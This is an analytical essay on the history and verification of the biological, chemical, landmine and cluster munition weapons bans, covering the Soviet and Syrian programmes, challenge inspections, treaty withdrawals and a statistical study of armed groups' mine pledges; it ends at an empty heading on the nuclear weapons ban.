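The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war, but not their manufacture, and many of its parties reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, expecting armies to give them up more easily than chemical ones. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States on 25 November 1969. His advisers thought them slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also wanted to discourage poorer states from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

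Since the United States had given up biological weapons without asking for anything in return, it thought it had little to lose if another party cheated, and it did not insist on inspections. The Soviet Union refused to allow foreign inspectors in any case. It had wanted one treaty to ban both biological and chemical weapons, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the superpowers agreed on a text within months. Under that text, a party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

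The ban on chemical weapons took another two decades. Armies held them in large quantities and had plans for using them, so the United States would not accept a ban it could not verify. The biological ban came first, and without inspectors, largely because governments did not much value the weapons they were giving up. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, it was a shallow treaty for the United States and Britain, which no longer had such weapons, but it would have been a deep one for the Soviet Union.

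### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's records and receive ratifications. It was expanding its biological weapons programme as it joined. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed weapons alongside the military's laboratories. Estimates of the programme's workforce at its peak in the 1980s run as high as 60,000. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and bred strains that could resist antibiotics. In a war, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months.

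Western governments had little idea of the scale of the Soviet program. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but fermenters for vaccines look much like fermenters for weapons. The best early clue came from an accident in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised the matter in 1980, but the convention gave it no way to force a visit. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, one of some American scientists who had found the meat explanation plausible, was able to take a team there in 1992. The team mapped the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

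By then defectors had revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Kanatzhan Alibekov, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end, and the three governments agreed to exchange visits. But Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s.

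The convention's only effect on the Soviet Union was that it had to hide its biological weapons programme. Iraq and South Africa also ran secret programmes after signing, but few other states are known to have tried to develop the weapons. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the negotiations by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. That may be right, but Nixon's advisers had concluded before the treaty existed that the weapons were of little military use, and other governments could have reached the same view without it.

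### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet revelations and the war with Iraq persuaded the parties to reconsider verification. Experts first examined 21 possible measures, and in 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention. By 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare facilities such as vaccine plants and high-security laboratories. Inspectors would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations on request.

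In July 2001 the new administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft protocol and said that no amendment could save it. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The group took decisions by consensus, so one refusal could stop it. Several delegations wanted to continue, and the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) argues that they could have done so without the consensus rule. They might then have finished a protocol, though probably without the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

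That September, newspapers reported that American agencies had built a small germ plant from commercial equipment, to see how easily a terrorist could build one, and planned to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The government called the work defensive and legal, but an inspector who came across it might not have been sure, and the same activities in Iran or Russia would have looked like a weapons programme. This is a severe form of the transparency–security trade-off, because inspections could reveal the gaps in a country's defences.

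### The working group in 2026

Verification stayed off the agenda for two decades. It came back in 2022, partly because Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons, according to Arms Control Today (2024). The parties set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening the convention, "including possible legally binding measures". The group has seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification.

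The group was supposed to finish in December 2025, but by then it had agreed only about half of its draft report. Its February 2026 session made modest progress. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of the text, either formally or in informal consultations. Agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and informal agreement may not hold. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted informally. The group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early and told them to think about whether they wanted to be serious.

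The remaining disputes are partly about trade. Importing states want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporting states want to decide for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also describes these transfer controls as deeply contested. The other disputes are political. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions. In August the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Russia's objections about observers have also limited the convention's annual meetings to procedural matters for three years running, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more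 consultations* (2025).

The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the parties will get a scientific advisory body, a mechanism for technical cooperation and a new working group on compliance and verification, all subject to the review conference in 2027, but inspectors would still be years away. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned in August that the whole process could implode if the session fails. Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether they would get further by working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

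### Trump's verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This surprised the delegates in Geneva, because American governments had avoided the subject since 2001. Russia called the idea brilliant. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) argued that the political signal mattered more than the technology, and urged diplomats to build on that signal quickly. Fluegel found no expert who thought AI could close the verification gap by itself.

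The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and very little followed. The White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no working paper to the December session. On 15 December it held a lunchtime event. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion topic. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification, he said only that AI might eventually support it, and he closed by calling for new thinking on the subject. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, describes the other speakers' presentations as mostly introductory. The State Department held another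 event in February 2026, this time with speakers from industry.

The Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could analyse verification data faster and on a larger scale than human analysts. Because the convention obliges no state to open a laboratory or hand over its production records, the software would have to rely on voluntary reports and public sources. These are unlikely to reveal a programme that a government is hiding.

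### How the chemical convention works

Under the chemical convention, a state must declare any chemical weapons within 30 days of becoming a party, along with the plants that made them and a large part of its civilian chemical industry. Three lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by risk:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no peaceful use. A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
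- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and dyes but is also one step from mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

Inspectors then make routine visits to industrial plants. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and may stay up to four days. They compare production records with the equipment, and may take samples to check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW carries out roughly 240 industry inspections a year, and about 5,000 plants are open to inspection. If it chose plants at random, it would visit each one about once every 20 years on average, but it visits those that handle riskier chemicals more often.

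The OPCW also supervised the destruction of declared weapons, with inspectors on site while the destruction plants ran. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Both missed the original 2007 deadline and the extended one of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, which completed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

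This is an impressive result, but the treaty did not cause all of it. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to make deep cuts. India is better evidence that the treaty constrained a state. It had publicly denied having chemical weapons, but on joining it declared more than 1,000 tonnes of mustard gas, and it had destroyed it all by 2009. Libya shows that declarations can be incomplete. It joined in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but after the 2011 revolution its new government found mustard gas shells that Muammar Gaddafi had kept back.

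### Challenge inspections

To find such hidden weapons, the convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, locking away papers or letting inspectors into only a random sample of rooms.

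These protections came largely from the United States. In 1984 it proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, when it could count on the Soviet Union to refuse. Gorbachev's government accepted the principle in 1987. American officials then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at the most secret American sites, and by 1991 the United States was arguing for restrictions. The law Congress passed to implement the convention gave the president power to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, which the convention does not allow.

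No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may deter some cheating, but it weakens each time a serious accusation leads to no request. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information, and can expect a retaliatory request. It also risks giving a guilty state a clean record, because a delay of four or five days before inspectors get access may be enough to empty a small laboratory. Governments have preferred informal questions and leaked intelligence, which are less risky.

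### Trade limits on outsiders

The chemical convention also penalizes states that stay out by restricting trade with them. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-parties, and since April 2000 the ban has also covered Schedule 2 chemicals. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party only if its government certifies that it will use them peacefully and not pass them on. These restrictions resemble the sanction on outsiders in Verdier's model of the NPT, except that every party applies them automatically.

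The threat of lost exports seems to have helped bring the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many Republican senators opposed ratification, arguing that the states of most concern would stay out or cheat. The American chemical industry lobbied for the treaty and warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force.

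Trade pressure works best on states that have a chemical industry and want to keep it. Egypt and North Korea are still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, as is Israel, which signed but never ratified it. North Korea trades too little for trade limits to matter much. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear arsenal, and losing access to some chemicals has not changed its position. Syria also stayed out for 16 years, until a threat of air strikes brought it in.

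### Syria

On 21 August 2013, during the Syrian civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area of suburbs near Damascus. They killed hundreds of people. The United States put the death toll at 1,429 and prepared to bomb President Bashar al-Assad's forces. Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, and a UN Security Council resolution made the disarmament plan binding. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken them all out of the country by June 2014, while the war continued, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. The last of the declared stock was destroyed by January 2016.

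But Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. They dropped chlorine from helicopters. Syria had not had to declare its chlorine because the chemical has so many ordinary uses, but using it as a weapon is illegal. They had also kept some sarin, which killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. A joint UN-OPCW investigation blamed the government, partly because impurities in the sarin matched a precursor from Syria's stockpile.

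Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over earlier attacks, and in November 2017 Russia ended the joint investigation by vetoing its renewal. No state has a veto in the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted to let the organisation itself identify who was responsible for attacks. Its new team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one in Douma that killed 43 people. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. Another OPCW team spent a decade questioning Syria about gaps in its declaration, but the government kept amending its answers and the organisation never accepted the declaration as complete.

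Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government promised to destroy whatever remained of the chemical weapons programme and invited inspectors, and the first OPCW team arrived in March 2025. By that spring the organisation suspected that more than 100 sites might be connected to the programme, far more than Assad had declared. Its teams have since visited undeclared sites, taken samples, and interviewed people who worked on the weapons. They may never get a full account, because Israel bombed suspected chemical sites in the days after Assad fell and probably destroyed evidence along with any weapons.

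The convention did change what Syria could do. Without the 1,300 tonnes, Assad's forces mostly had to rely on chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin. The threat of bombing brought this about, while the convention supplied the inspectors and a legal procedure that Assad and Russia could accept. Once the threat receded, inspectors could document violations but not stop them, and they got proper access only after a revolution.

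### When the accused is a major power

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. A local woman later died. Six months before the attack, the OPCW had certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Britain accused the Russian state, and Russia denied it.

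Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples rather than demanding a challenge inspection. The laboratories confirmed the agent's identity, though chemical analysis alone could not show who had made it. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. In 2019 the convention's members, including Russia, added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. But in August 2020 an agent of the same family poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. When 45 states sent Russia formal questions the following year, it replied with questions of its own.

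The United States has since accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW has found riot-control gas, which is illegal in warfare, in samples from the front. In 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. This was a diplomatic setback, but no inspector has visited a suspected Russian laboratory.

In 2022 Russia became the first state to take a complaint to the UN Security Council under the biological convention, claiming that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia has since repeated such claims. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's security council, said that more than 300 laboratories around the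 world were part of a secret American-led network. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reported that he offered no documented evidence.

Nobody could force a great power to admit inspectors in either case. But the OPCW could at least identify the chemical that poisoned the Skripals, which made Russia's denials harder to believe. The biological convention has no body that could test Medvedev's claims, which also leaves an innocent state with no recognised way to clear its name.

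### Why only one ban has inspectors

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered an explanation in 2023, based on 24 military technologies. They argue that two properties of a technology shape the arms control it allows. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use. When these look alike, other states need closer inspection to detect cheating. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When its use is widespread, an inspector checking one weapon can learn a great deal about other weapons or about commercial secrets.

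Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control agreement is easiest when a technology has few uses and its military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart, as with long-range missiles in the 1970s. When the uses are few but hard to tell apart, as with nuclear technology, states need intrusive inspections and can accept them. Agreement is hardest when the technology is widely used and the uses are hard to tell apart, because states need close inspection but find it too revealing. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone and put five technologies in it: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, spacecraft since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only arms control agreement they find among these is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for their theory because nobody can verify it. They class chemical weapons with nuclear technology, as hard to distinguish from civilian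 technology but with a narrow military role.

Iraq provides good evidence that biological weapons programmes are hard to detect. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors had far stronger powers there than any treaty provides, but they still needed four years to expose the biological programme. Its main factory, Al Hakam, passed as a plant for making animal feed. The giveaway was paperwork showing that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, many times what its hospitals could have used. A chemical arsenal is easier to find because it needs tonnes of agent and thousands of shells to matter in war. A biological programme may have no stockpile to count, since a few vials of bacteria can grow into a new stock within weeks.

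The second property explains less. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as having narrow military uses and civilian counterparts throughout the economy. That description puts the two in the same category, so the contrast between the treaties depends heavily on how Vaynman and Volpe classified each weapon. The timing also fits their theory poorly. Biotechnology was barely an industry in 1972, when scientists published the first genetic engineering experiments, so inspectors would have had few commercial secrets to steal. The convention has no inspectors because the Soviet Union refused them and the United States did not think verification worthwhile for these weapons.

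A rival explanation puts more weight on companies and politics. American chemical manufacturers took part in the talks on the chemical convention for years and tested inspections in their own plants. They won protection for their trade secrets and then campaigned for ratification. The American drug industry opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. A drug company's most valuable asset may be one strain of microbe or one step in a process, which an inspector could carry away in a sample. This explanation partly overlaps with Vaynman and Volpe's argument about integration, but adds that companies can organise for or against a treaty and that negotiators can sometimes win them over with better safeguards.

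Politics mattered as well. The chemical talks succeeded at the end of the Cold War, after Gorbachev had accepted foreign inspectors and when the superpowers trusted each other more than before or since. The biological protocol reached its final stage just as a new American administration that distrusted such treaties took office. European governments with large drug industries had supported the protocol, so the technology had not made inspections unacceptable to everyone. The protocol could probably have existed without the United States, or with it under a different president. It is much more doubtful that its inspectors would have caught a programme like the Soviet one, given how long it took to find Iraq's.

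## Landmines, cluster munitions and the nuclear weapons ban: treaties the main military powers did not join

The United States, Russia and China belong to the chemical and biological weapons conventions, but they have not joined three later weapons bans. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlaws antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outlaws weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, some of which don't explode at first but kill people years later. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons for every member, with no exception for the five states the NPT allows to keep them.

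All three treaties are open to every state. Their supporters expected the biggest military powers to refuse to join, but went ahead, hoping that clear bans would stigmatize the weapons enough to also change the behavior of states that did not join.

### Leaving the consensus talks

Governments first tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on new limits but not on a ban, because several military powers wanted to keep their mines. That October, Canada invited the governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by asking them to negotiate a treaty and return in December 1997 to sign it.

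Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a total ban on anti-personnel mines could take full part in the final talks, in Oslo in September 1997, and a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute. The United States arrived late and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, a long transition period and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other delegations refused, and the United States could not block the text. They adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in December. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states to take effect, so no single country could delay it, and it entered into force in March 1999.

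Norway repeated the method after consensus talks on cluster munitions stalled in November 2006. Three months later, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. The last conference, in Dublin in May 2008, again allowed votes, and 94 states signed the treaty that December. In one large concession to allies of the United States, the negotiators allowed a member's forces to fight alongside a non-member that uses cluster munitions.

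This way of negotiating, which some campaigners want to copy for autonomous weapons, produces a strict text quickly because reluctant states cannot weaken it, but those states then have little reason to sign. Downs and colleagues left open whether governments must choose between depth and broad membership. More than 160 states joined the mine ban, which kept its depth, but few of them had large arsenals.

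### Self-reporting, with campaigners as the watchdog

The mine ban gives each member four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear its minefields. Members report on their own progress every year. Members can vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect, but the treaty has no standing inspectors.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines does most of the checking. This network of non-governmental organisations shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the mine treaty. Its researchers publish a yearly survey based on governments' reports, the press, local partners and some field visits. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* calls the project the "de facto monitoring regime" for both the mine and the cluster munitions treaties, but says it is not a formal inspection system.

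Volunteers can monitor a ban on mines far better than a ban on germ weapons. A laid mine eventually injures someone or deminers find it, and its markings often show who made it. Mines in a locked depot are much harder to find, so volunteer monitoring detects use well but storage and production poorly. Even use can be hard to attribute. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow treaty member, of laying new mines on their disputed border, and Cambodia denied it. In November 2026 the Emirati newspaper The National reported that the campaign's researchers had still not confirmed who was right.

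The watchdog also campaigns for the treaties it monitors, which gives it a reason to present them as successful, but it has reported members' failures for years. Greece should have destroyed its mines by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, and both still have some. More than 50 members have not passed adequate laws to enforce the ban at home. Of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines to meet in 2025, 26 had been working on their minefields for 20 years or more. Members that miss a clearance deadline usually receive an extension.

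### What members gave up

Human Rights Watch (2026), a co-founder of the campaign, reports that 94 countries have emptied their stockpiles, destroying over 55 million mines. Of the 162 current members, 157 report having no stockpiled mines. The political scientist Daniel Drezner doubted the treaty's importance partly because most signatories had no mines when they ratified it. The number of countries that destroyed stockpiles weakens this objection, though destroying an ageing stock is a small sacrifice for a state that expects no war.

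Poland's record shows how hard it is to attribute the destruction of mines to the treaty. Poland reported destroying 1,055,971 mines in all, according to *Poland*, a page on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. But only 16,957 of them were left when the treaty became binding on Poland in 2013, so it had destroyed more than 98 percent of its stock before it had a legal duty to do so. It had signed the treaty in 1997 and may have been preparing to join, or it may have stopped wanting the mines. The treaty more clearly constrained Finland, which has a long border with Russia and for years regarded mines as part of its defence. Finland joined in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

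### The effect on outsiders

More than 50 states have made antipersonnel mines, but by 2025 the campaign listed only 12 that still made them or kept the option of doing so. Four of the states that had stopped were outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States.

The United States is the strongest evidence that a ban can influence a major power that refuses to join. From 1997 until 2024 it produced no new antipersonnel mines, gave none to other countries, and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. In 2022 President Joe Biden's administration promised to follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except on the Korean peninsula.

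But some of this restraint predates the treaty. The American moratorium on exporting mines began in October 1992, the same month six organisations founded the international campaign. Public pressure and the army's access to better weapons could explain both the moratorium and the later restraint, even without a treaty.

American restraint has since ended. In November and December 2024 Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the 2022 policy and ordered a new one that lets commanders use mines anywhere in the world if the mines are designed to disarm themselves after a time, though the treaty bans these too. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the campaign's finding that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover, in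 or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The evidence comes from photographs and video that researchers matched to locations.

Russia never showed comparable restraint. Its use of mines in Ukraine since 2022 has contributed to the most extensive mining of any country in decades, according to the campaign's researchers, cited in *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report published by Boursorama. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaign began its surveys in 1999. The ban seems to have put reputational pressure on governments that had alternatives to mines and faced campaigners at home, but not on the governments that used mines most.

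The cluster munitions treaty has a similar record. It has 112 members, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by a member since the treaty's adoption in 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them members, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. One unresolved case is the use of cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026, since Mali is a member.

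Screening, the tendency of states to join treaties they would have complied with anyway, only partly explains why members of the cluster munitions treaty have complied perfectly while states outside it have used the weapons heavily. Britain fired cluster shells in Iraq in 2003, but it later joined the treaty and had destroyed its stock by the end of 2013. The ban may also have affected American industry. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing fewer orders and the difficulty of getting sales approved. By then, several treaty members had banned investment in companies that made cluster bombs.

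That pressure did not last either. The United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2026 the United States and Türkiye both disclosed plans to send more. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the treaty. When members met in Laos in September 2026 to agree on a five-year plan, 74 of the 112 sent delegations, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*. The most concrete news on membership was Timor-Leste's declaration that it intends to join.

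### Armed groups

Armed groups are among the actors the mine ban targets, but only states can join it. In 2024, improvised mines, mostly made and laid by these groups, caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties that the campaign recorded from mines and other leftover explosives, more than any other type of device.

Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has invited these groups to sign its own "deed of commitment", which bans making, using and transferring antipersonnel mines. Signatories also agree to help with clearance and to accept visits from Geneva Call's monitors.

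Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, tested whether the pledge works. They start from a model in which a government and a rebel group each decide whether to give up mines. The government mainly weighs w, the military disadvantage of giving up mines, against r, the reputation it gains by signing first. If the rebels sign and the government still refuses, it looks worse than they do and loses 2r.

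Suppose w is 5 and r is 3. A government that means to keep its word would lose 2 by signing first, so it doesn't sign. If the rebels then sign, the government loses 6 by refusing and 5 by signing, so it signs. A group's pledge can therefore bring a reluctant government into the treaty. Something like this may have happened in Sudan, where the main southern rebel movement signed in October 2001 and the government joined the mine ban two years later. If the government signs first, the model predicts that the rebels won't, because they already benefit from the government's restraint. In the data, groups rarely signed after their government had.

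To measure the effect on behaviour, Gleditsch and colleagues paired each government with each group that had fought it, in the countries where Geneva Call worked, and followed the pairs year by year until 2009. They faced the same selection problem as von Stein and handled it in a similar way. They jointly estimated the government's decision to join, the group's decision to sign and the use of mines, and allowed the unmeasured causes of all three to be related.

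| Who made the promise | Effect on its own mine use, simple comparison | Effect after modelling the decision to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Governments (mine ban) | −0.65 (standard error 0.23) | −0.55 (0.44) |
| Armed groups (Geneva Call's pledge) | 0.04 (0.31) | −1.02 (0.47) |

A negative number means that signatories were less likely to use mines. For armed groups, the effect appeared only after the correction, because the groups that signed had been more likely than others to use mines, for reasons the data don't capture. One probable reason is that Geneva Call mainly approaches groups that already use mines. Gleditsch and colleagues suggest that the pledge works because it offers rebels a rare chance of international recognition, or because rebels are especially vulnerable to monitoring.

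For governments, the data neither confirm nor rule out a real effect of the treaty. The estimate changed little, from −0.65 to −0.55, but its uncertainty nearly doubled. Gleditsch and colleagues' conclusion that the effect disappears is therefore too strong.

The result for armed groups also has weaknesses. It rests on 266 yearly observations, and few groups signed. Of the 41 groups that had signed by 2009, 17 were in Somalia, although the main findings mostly held when Gleditsch and colleagues excluded it. Their measure of mine use also includes bombs that a fighter sets off by remote control, which neither ban covers. Individual cases are ambiguous. The Sudanese rebels had already stopped using mines when they signed. The Colombian guerrilla group FARC never signed, but began removing its mines in 2015 as part of a peace process.

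New pledges have slowed since the period studied. At least 70 armed groups have renounced mines since 1997, 48 of them through Geneva Call, but none did so between January 2024 and October 2025. In Colombia, officials recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024, 13 percent more than the year before, and blamed 708 of them on FARC fighters who had rejected the peace agreement.

### Five members leave

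In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became the first states to withdraw from the mine ban. All five border Russia, which is not bound by the ban and has the world's largest stock of mines. In the winter of 2022–23 Russia built a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long in southern Ukraine, and its dense minefields helped to defeat Ukraine's counter-offensive the following summer, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said in March 2025 that they wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons they might use.

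Their armed forces had recently given different advice. Latvia's military command recommended staying in the treaty in January 2024, saying that more modern weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not need to leave. Finland's defence forces said in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. The armed forces may have changed their minds, but the governments probably also wanted to send Russia a signal. ICDS points out that announcing the decision helps to deter an attack and complicates Russian planning, even before anyone has laid a mine.

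The withdrawals are leading to new production. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from Polish manufacturers, about 14 times as many as it destroyed, and production could begin by the end of 2026. Polish officials have talked of laying the mines along the border and exporting them to allies. Finland plans to begin making a million mines in 2028. Latvia and Lithuania also intend to develop or buy them. The Baltic states say they would lay antipersonnel mines only if fighting broke out.

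The five governments faced few consequences for leaving the Ottawa treaty. At least 22 members expressed concern, as did the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and campaigners delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the remaining members recorded their "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too mild. But the five rely for their security on NATO allies, who were more sympathetic. Canada, which had led the Ottawa process and has troops in Latvia, regretted the withdrawals and blamed Russia for them. A treaty that relies on reputation can do little to keep a government from leaving when its closest partners understand its reasons.

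The withdrawals also show that the ban had constrained these states until they thought they might have to fight an enemy that was not bound by it. They kept no operational stocks while they were members, even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and they gave formal notice before rearming.

### Withdrawal in wartime and Ukraine's suspension

Article 20 of the mine ban allows a member to leave six months after it gives notice and explains its reasons in full. If the member is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over, a rule the NPT lacks. Without this rule, a state could promise to give up mines in peacetime and withdraw as soon as it had a use for them.

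But the rule also gives a state that expects to be attacked a reason to leave early. According to ICDS, this is part of why the five withdrew when they did. They could see that Ukraine, which had ratified the treaty in 2005, could no longer withdraw because it had been at war with Russia since the full-scale invasion of 2022.

On 18 July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it would "suspend the operation" of the mine ban treaty until the war ended. The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which in some cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had accepted the ban counting on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

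This argument is weak. Members of the mine ban promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", and the treaty allows no reservations. War can hardly be an unforeseen change for a treaty meant to restrict weapons in war. The campaign adds that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents a state from relying on changed circumstances during an armed conflict. ICDS accepts that general international law may sometimes permit suspension when a treaty has no provision on it, but also finds Ukraine's case hard to sustain.

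At a meeting in December 2025 that Ukraine did not attend, the other members agreed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Since then Ukraine has continued to acquire, make and use antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones and types that drones can drop. Other members could try to take it to court, but they would first have to establish that any member may sue over a breach that has not harmed it directly, and none seems eager to sue a country under invasion. The treaty still legally binds Ukraine, but criticism has been the only penalty for violating it.

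### Three new members

The Marshall Islands ratified the mine ban treaty in March 2025, Tonga acceded that June, and Lebanon has joined since, while five states have left. The treaty has 162 members, down from a peak of 166 in 2025, and 35 states are outside it.

The new members do not offset the losses in military terms. The Marshall Islands has no army and Tonga's is tiny, so the treaty requires almost nothing new of either. Lebanon is a better argument for the ban because it joined during a conflict, and its neighbours Israel and Syria are both outside the treaty. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, cites it as proof that a threatened state can still accept the ban. But the government's accession does not oblige Hezbollah, which has its own armed forces, to give up mines.

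### The nuclear weapons ban

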